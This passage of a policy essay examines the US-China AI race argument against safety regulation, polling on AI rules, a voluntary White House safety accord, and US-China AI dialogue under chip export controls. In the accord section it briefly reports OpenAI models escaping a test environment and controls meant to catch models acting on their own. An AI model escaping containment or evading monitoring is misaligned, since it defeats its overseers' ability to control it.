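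The argument was more prominent in Congress the following year. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but it did not become law. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, made similar claims in television advertisements and said that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". That August a political fund called Leading the Future launched with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain superiority in AI.

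### Whether safety advocates supplied the argument

Some people worried about catastrophe, including Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, have themselves described AI as a contest that democracies must win. But opponents of safety rules probably did not get this argument, perhaps their best, from them. Zuckerberg was using it three years before Anthropic existed and six years before either man published his essay on the subject. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, already treated the race as an established narrative and warned that it made technical precautions less likely. The idea was therefore available to Andreessen Horowitz in 2024 without borrowing from either man.

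Safety advocates may still have made the argument stronger. Zuckerberg had spoken of falling behind competitors, which can be reversed. After the release of ChatGPT, some officials in the Biden administration came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate for good. Transformer attributes this thinking partly to the network around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly describes an early concern with misuse by anyone that "morphed into a focus on China". A 90-day review looks far more harmful if a few months could decide who dominates permanently than if it only loses some sales.

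But the Trump officials who later used the race to oppose regulation did not all share this belief. Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and Sacks measured victory by how much of the world runs on American technology. Transformer's history also includes no case where an opponent quoted Amodei or Aschenbrenner to argue against a safety rule.

The clearer disadvantage for safety advocates is that they have fewer replies available. If a company calls Chinese superiority a grave danger when it asks for chip controls, it cannot easily say the race doesn't matter when a senator cites it to oppose safety tests. The company has to argue that the tests would take little time or that they are worth the delay.

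### Whether safety rules lose the race

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes that kind of case in detail. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win in AI. He sets aside whether the race is real and asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure even if it is. He finds three assumptions behind the belief and rejects each of them:

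1. **A lead gained through speed will last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
2. **Removing rules speeds up innovation substantially.** He cites research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness, and argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors.
3. **The extra speed brings more security than the lost safeguards did.** He argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

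His first reply can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who believes America is only months ahead, and that the first country to reach AGI will win for good, could conclude that America cannot spare even a few weeks. The 9% and 2% also appear to be Stanford's chatbot-voting figures, which probably understate the gap. The second reply relies heavily on examples from other industries. Rules on car exhausts may have encouraged better engines, but that is weak evidence about the cost of testing a frontier model.

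His third reply is the strongest because it applies no matter which country is ahead. A model that helps terrorists make a virus endangers Americans even if no Chinese model can do the same. Thieves may also copy the model, so a country that builds dangerous systems quickly and guards them badly could end up giving them to its rival.

China's record is more direct evidence on the second assumption. Sheehan (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up during that time. Its 2023 rule on generative AI makes developers register their models and test them before public release. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and a model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, and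 others gave up on generative AI.

Sheehan gives talent, capital and computing power more weight than regulation in explaining how China caught up, and he does not claim that regulation helped. He also notes that American companies had since regained some of their advantage. His evidence shows that a country can make fast progress under heavy regulation, but it doesn't rule out that the rules held China back. Delays may also hurt a follower less than a leader, because the follower can learn from the leader's products, partly by distilling them. The Chinese tests were mainly for censorship, but they were far more demanding than a voluntary 30-day preview, so it is hard to believe that the American order would have decided the race.

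### How the argument works on voters

The closest thing to a controlled test is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by a research group then at Oxford. It told all its American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some read nothing more. The others read one of three short articles:

- a call to invest heavily and stay ahead of China, quoting a national security official;
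- a warning that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, quoting Elon Musk;
- the same warning with an appeal to common humanity, quoting Stephen Hawking.

The nationalist article barely changed opinions. Reading the Musk article reduced agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27%, while the Hawking article had little effect. Respondents saw little conflict between competing and cooperating, since their answers on military investment and on working with China were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

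Even the experiment's comparison group read that a race was beginning, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the idea of a race. The questions covered military spending and cooperation with China, not safety rules for American developers.

In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, 66% of Americans at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development at home, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted development as fast as possible. The race argument therefore seems to have reduced support for limits by about 16 points. But the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, so some of the change may come from asking twice or from the wording.

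Most people also support rules when polls present the choice as a trade-off. In April 2026, Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might cede the lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had 1,202 adults read arguments for and against making AI programs pass a government test before anyone could use them for decisions in areas such as hiring and health care. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59% and 69% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. But 79% supported the tests,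 so some people did so despite finding an opposing argument convincing.

Many Americans still care about competition with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of adults considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead, while 36% thought China was. Many of the people Trump was addressing therefore probably did not believe that the United States had a lead to protect.

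Some opponents of American rules might accept rules that also bound China. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. The obstacle is distrust of China, since 74% of respondents in the New Majority poll did not expect the Chinese Communist Party to keep such an agreement.

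The argument appears to work better on presidents than on the public. The day after Trump postponed his order, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. That same week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked him to make such tests compulsory. A few telephone calls on the day of the postponement outweighed this support for testing, but the support may help explain why he signed the order 12 days later.

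### Safety measures from a government that wants to win

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and describes the plan as a roadmap for winning. Its contents list, which Chiang reproduces, also includes several chapters on security, covering critical infrastructure protection, secure design of AI systems, responses to AI incidents and enforcement of chip controls. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, which were at varying stages of progress by late August 2026.

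Most of these security measures would not delay an American developer's next release. A government that wants to win the race has every reason to protect its power grid from hackers and keep chips from its rival. Pre-release review is a harder test of its priorities because it might slow its own companies down. In June 2026 the administration accepted a voluntary version, and within the month it had restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Once officials saw a specific danger, they acted despite the race, even against the country's leading developers.

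The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was also voluntary but went further than the June order. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Zuckerberg, who had reportedly helped stop the May order, spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence in the technology. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

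On 3 December officials and the companies set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each company to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Each must also announce how it will introduce controls that monitor "the alignment of models" and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

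Unlike the Diffusion Framework and CAISI's list of risks, these controls mention alignment and are partly meant to catch a model that acts on its own. They came after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July, so officials had a real case in mind as well as a theoretical risk.

The accord has the same weaknesses as most voluntary agreements. Each company hires its own auditor, and the announced milestones include no penalty for missing a date and no power to stop a release. No deadline had passed by early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the companies would comply. When they signed, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Sacks had warned Trump in May about a voluntary system becoming compulsory in this way.

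## What bundling does to safety talks with China

A safety agreement that also bound China would answer the argument that American safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race to China. Many people who want such an agreement also support chip controls, and some describe the controls as a form of AI safety. That description may make Chinese researchers and officials suspicious of everything else Americans propose in the name of safety.

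### Whether export controls are "AI safety"

According to a reply on Substack, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Zilan Qian's essay "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'" argues that Americans who equate export controls with AI safety set back AI safety in China and elsewhere. Her examples are AI researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls, or assumed that Chinese people would support it. She asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research, and quotes the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on where they sit.

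Suppose an American group that lobbies for chip controls as a safety measure also asks a Chinese laboratory to share reports of dangerous model behaviour. The laboratory has to consider whether the request is another way of slowing China down. A Chinese scientist who supports the request may have to explain to colleagues why they should trust people who want to cut off their supply of chips.

The Substack reply accepts most of Qian's observations but attributes what Qian observed to a mistake in American researchers' reasoning. The researchers assume that everyone wants to avoid extinction, that fewer developers of powerful AI means less risk, and therefore that everyone should support the controls. They overlook who the remaining developers will be. A control that reduces the danger to the whole world can still create "winners and losers", and the losers will not welcome it.

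This is a good answer to anyone who denies that the controls can reduce risk. But Qian's complaint is also about trust, and the reply concedes much of it by telling Americans not to expect Chinese help. The reply also says that safety researchers, China hawks and protectionists all support the controls for different reasons. A Chinese official can't easily tell which group a given rule was written to please.

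The reply's second argument is that the United States can contain China and cooperate with it at the same time, because different institutions do each job. The US government and the RAND Corporation work on export controls, while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI, which works on safety in China, talk to Chinese developers. The developers can trust these groups even if they distrust the US government and RAND. The reply ranks this combination above containment alone, and containment alone above relying on engagement.

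Separate institutions probably help among researchers, but they are harder to maintain in government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated the channel for AI incidents that the two countries announced in September 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that two months later he praised an agreement with Xi Jinping on military AI and promised "proper chip restrictions" in the same interview.

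Some safety knowledge is also hard to share without undermining the controls. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety features, the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI, could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". As a precedent, it cites American officials' hesitation to give Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, for fear that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. A more controllable AI system might similarly end up in more dangerous military roles. This concern applies less to warnings about a specific incident, which may be why both governments could accept a channel for them.

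The reply ends by questioning whether Chinese frontier models are dangerous enough to justify holding them back. As a compromise, it suggests that Washington could stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent computing power, with monitoring for dangerous work. The argument about danger looks weaker since Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in July 2026. Renting would give Chinese developers access that Washington could later withdraw, but in November BIS moved to restrict renting as well.

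### Signs of damage

China's government reacted to that November rule within a day. A foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the United States had departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. Neither responded to the claim that the controls reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, which BIS had not made prominently.

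The controls have also taken up time in talks about safety. When the two governments first met to discuss AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation used part of the meeting to protest against American restrictions. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

Chinese commentators sometimes treat an American offer of safety talks as a competitive move. Asia Times (2026) reports that in July 2026, after news of the planned AI dialogue, state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. They expected more American curbs to follow. They had some reason for suspicion, since the planned agenda combined the risks of frontier models with the protection of intellectual property, and an American official could raise distillation under either heading.

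Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made a milder complaint shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) warned that if the two countries discussed AI only as rivals, they might miss one of the few areas where they could still cooperate. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, criticised Anthropic's proposals that month for the same reason. He argued that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier" (quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*).

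These are predictions and complaints, mostly from people who dislike the controls, and none of these people identifies a safety project that China abandoned because of the controls. The Geneva meeting is better evidence, but it shows only that the controls hindered a single meeting.

### Signs that cooperation continued

Official contacts continued after the chip controls began. In November 2024, two years after the first rules, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Between 2022 and early 2024, Chinese and Western participants also held eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI, two of them about the safety and governance of frontier models.

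Scientists also kept working together. Wired found that about 3% of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, roughly the same share as in 2024. But most of those papers were not about safety, and American export rules generally do not restrict published research. The figure is evidence that ordinary scientific ties continued, but it doesn't measure whether Chinese safety researchers trust American safety groups.

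Chinese concern about safety seems to have grown while the controls were in force. In February 2025, a month after the Diffusion Framework, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it describes as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks and international coordination more concretely. In July 2026 Xi made safety one of four main parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders, including a call to ensure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI is an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has reason to look for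 encouraging signs.

China's binding rules are mainly about content. A company must pass pre-release tests covering 31 listed risks, document where its training data came from, and file a plan for responding to forbidden output, as Lawfare explains. These rules give Chinese regulators experience with pre-release testing that an agreement could use. Enforcement may be a problem, though. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum essay on how AI treaties might fail, cites a 2025 report that found enforcement "selective and uneven" and driven by political campaigns. The essay also points out that China regulates civil nuclear power well, so weak enforcement is not inevitable.

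This evidence counts against the claim that chip controls make cooperation impossible, but it doesn't prove that the controls were harmless. China might have cooperated more without them, and a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reasons to adopt safety rules.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". They signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Global Times reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of the regular trade consultations, alongside talks on tariffs and investment.

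Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published a list of results with nearly the same wording on AI. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

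The claims from their next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, have much less support in writing:

| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' September lists |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September lists |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | The White House says both agreed, but China's list says "AI" |
| Some shared "guardrails" | Trump's remarks in November, without details |
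| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview in November |

Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks contained this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent also varied his wording, saying at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and at another limiting the promise to major operations. An army could use AI to pick individual targets under the second version but not the first.

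The September lists also promised another exchange by or in November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Chinese-language Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Abiri, who had argued that deregulation makes countries less secure, proposed discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a much more substantial subject than a hotline, and the American side was already wary of it. Michael Kratsios of the White House had said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

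BIS issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, which still went ahead. So a new control does not necessarily stop the two presidents from discussing AI. But Trump and Xi had many other reasons to meet, and the rule may still have affected what they could agree on.

### Controls as a bargaining chip

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Washington should be willing to loosen the controls in return for a safety agreement with China. He calls them "an act of aggression" and says they failed to stop China from building powerful AI. His colleague Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, disagrees. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on safety, and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure. He told Politico that a larger American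 lead would let the United States write the rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them.

McGuire's plan depends on the United States having such rules. By December 2026 the country had a voluntary preview for new models and a voluntary accord with six companies, so American negotiators had little domestic law to ask China to match. The problem with Mallaby's plan is that Beijing has little reason to make concessions to get the controls lifted if they have done as little as he suggests.

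Chatham House criticises both Biden and Trump for treating chips as a prize to withhold or bargain with, when smuggling and more efficient models were already making hardware a weaker point of control. Frequent policy changes also left allies unsure what to plan for. It recommends adding other controls, including limits on who can use powerful models over the internet and checks on customers who rent computing power. Its argument is about whether the chip controls work, but it also matters for bargaining with them. If the controls are losing their effect, an offer to lift them will be worth less every year, so a government that intends to trade them away should do it soon.

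More H200 licences would be a weak offer from Washington, because the United States already allowed China to buy the chip and Bessent complained in November of "a paucity of orders." Beijing would probably concede more for Nvidia's newer chips or for Dutch lithography machines, but those would also add most to the computing power that people fear could lead to catastrophe.

Trading chips for a safety commitment from China makes sense if the commitment reduces risk more than the chips increase it. Suppose China agreed to test whether each frontier model could help someone build biological weapons before its developer published the weights, and let outside experts watch the tests. That could easily be worth a limited number of chips. But China could stop the tests the following year and keep the chips. Washington could reduce this problem by delivering the chips in stages or by renting out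 computing power instead.

The United States has already suspended an export control in exchange for access to minerals. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Weeks later each side suspended its measure for a year, in a deal that may have been sensible but did nothing to make AI safer.

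Chinese officials learn from a trade like that to answer American restrictions with their own, so that they have something to exchange. They also have less reason to believe that the one traded away was about catastrophe, since a government that thought a sale could help cause mass deaths would not normally approve it in return for magnets. American industries that want something from China, from farmers to carmakers, gain a reason to lobby against the next restriction.

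The AI Overwatch Act would rule out a trade like that for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The president also couldn't offer the chips in exchange for a safety agreement unless Congress changed the law, and no draft described so far makes an exception for such an agreement.

### What Beijing mistrusts

The controls themselves, the reasons Americans give for them and the wider rivalry could each cause Chinese mistrust, and each would have different effects:

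- **If the controls cause it**, cooperation should fall after Washington tightens them and recover after it loosens them, whatever officials say.
- **If the justification causes it**, Chinese researchers should be warier of safety proposals from groups that call the controls "safety" than from groups that support the same controls for military reasons.
- **If the rivalry causes it**, disputes over tariffs or Taiwan should disrupt safety talks as much as chip rules do.

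A small episode in May 2025 came close to testing whether the justification for controls affects China's response. The Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export law, then softened this to a warning about the risks, without changing the guidance itself. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* reports that China's commerce ministry still condemned the guidance as "unilateral bullying". The softer wording did not prevent the condemnation, but the change concerned a legal threat, not safety.

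The rivalry clearly explains some of the mistrust. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, not chips. In October 2026 the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, which did not reduce China's access to chips. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and resolute opposition", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), and used almost the same words about the chip rule a month later. Because official protests follow such a fixed form, cancelled meetings and rejected proposals are better evidence of which measure did more harm.

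The AI dialogue began eight months after Washington loosened its controls in January 2026, but the timing is not a clean test of whether the controls had been holding talks back, because trade negotiations and alarming new models came in between. Washington also tightened its controls again in November without preventing the summit. If the controls were the main obstacle, that tightening should have hurt the dialogue more.

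That leaves Qian's claim about the label largely untested. Researchers could test it by showing Chinese AI scientists the same proposal for sharing incident reports and varying who sends it: a group with no position on chips, one that supports controls to weaken China's army, or one that supports them as AI safety. If the third group got the worst response, the safety label itself would be adding to the distrust. If the second and third got similar responses, both worse than the first, that would suggest the scientists object to the controls regardless of the reason. If they distrusted all three equally, the wider rivalry would be the more likely cause, and campaigners would gain little by changing what they call the controls.
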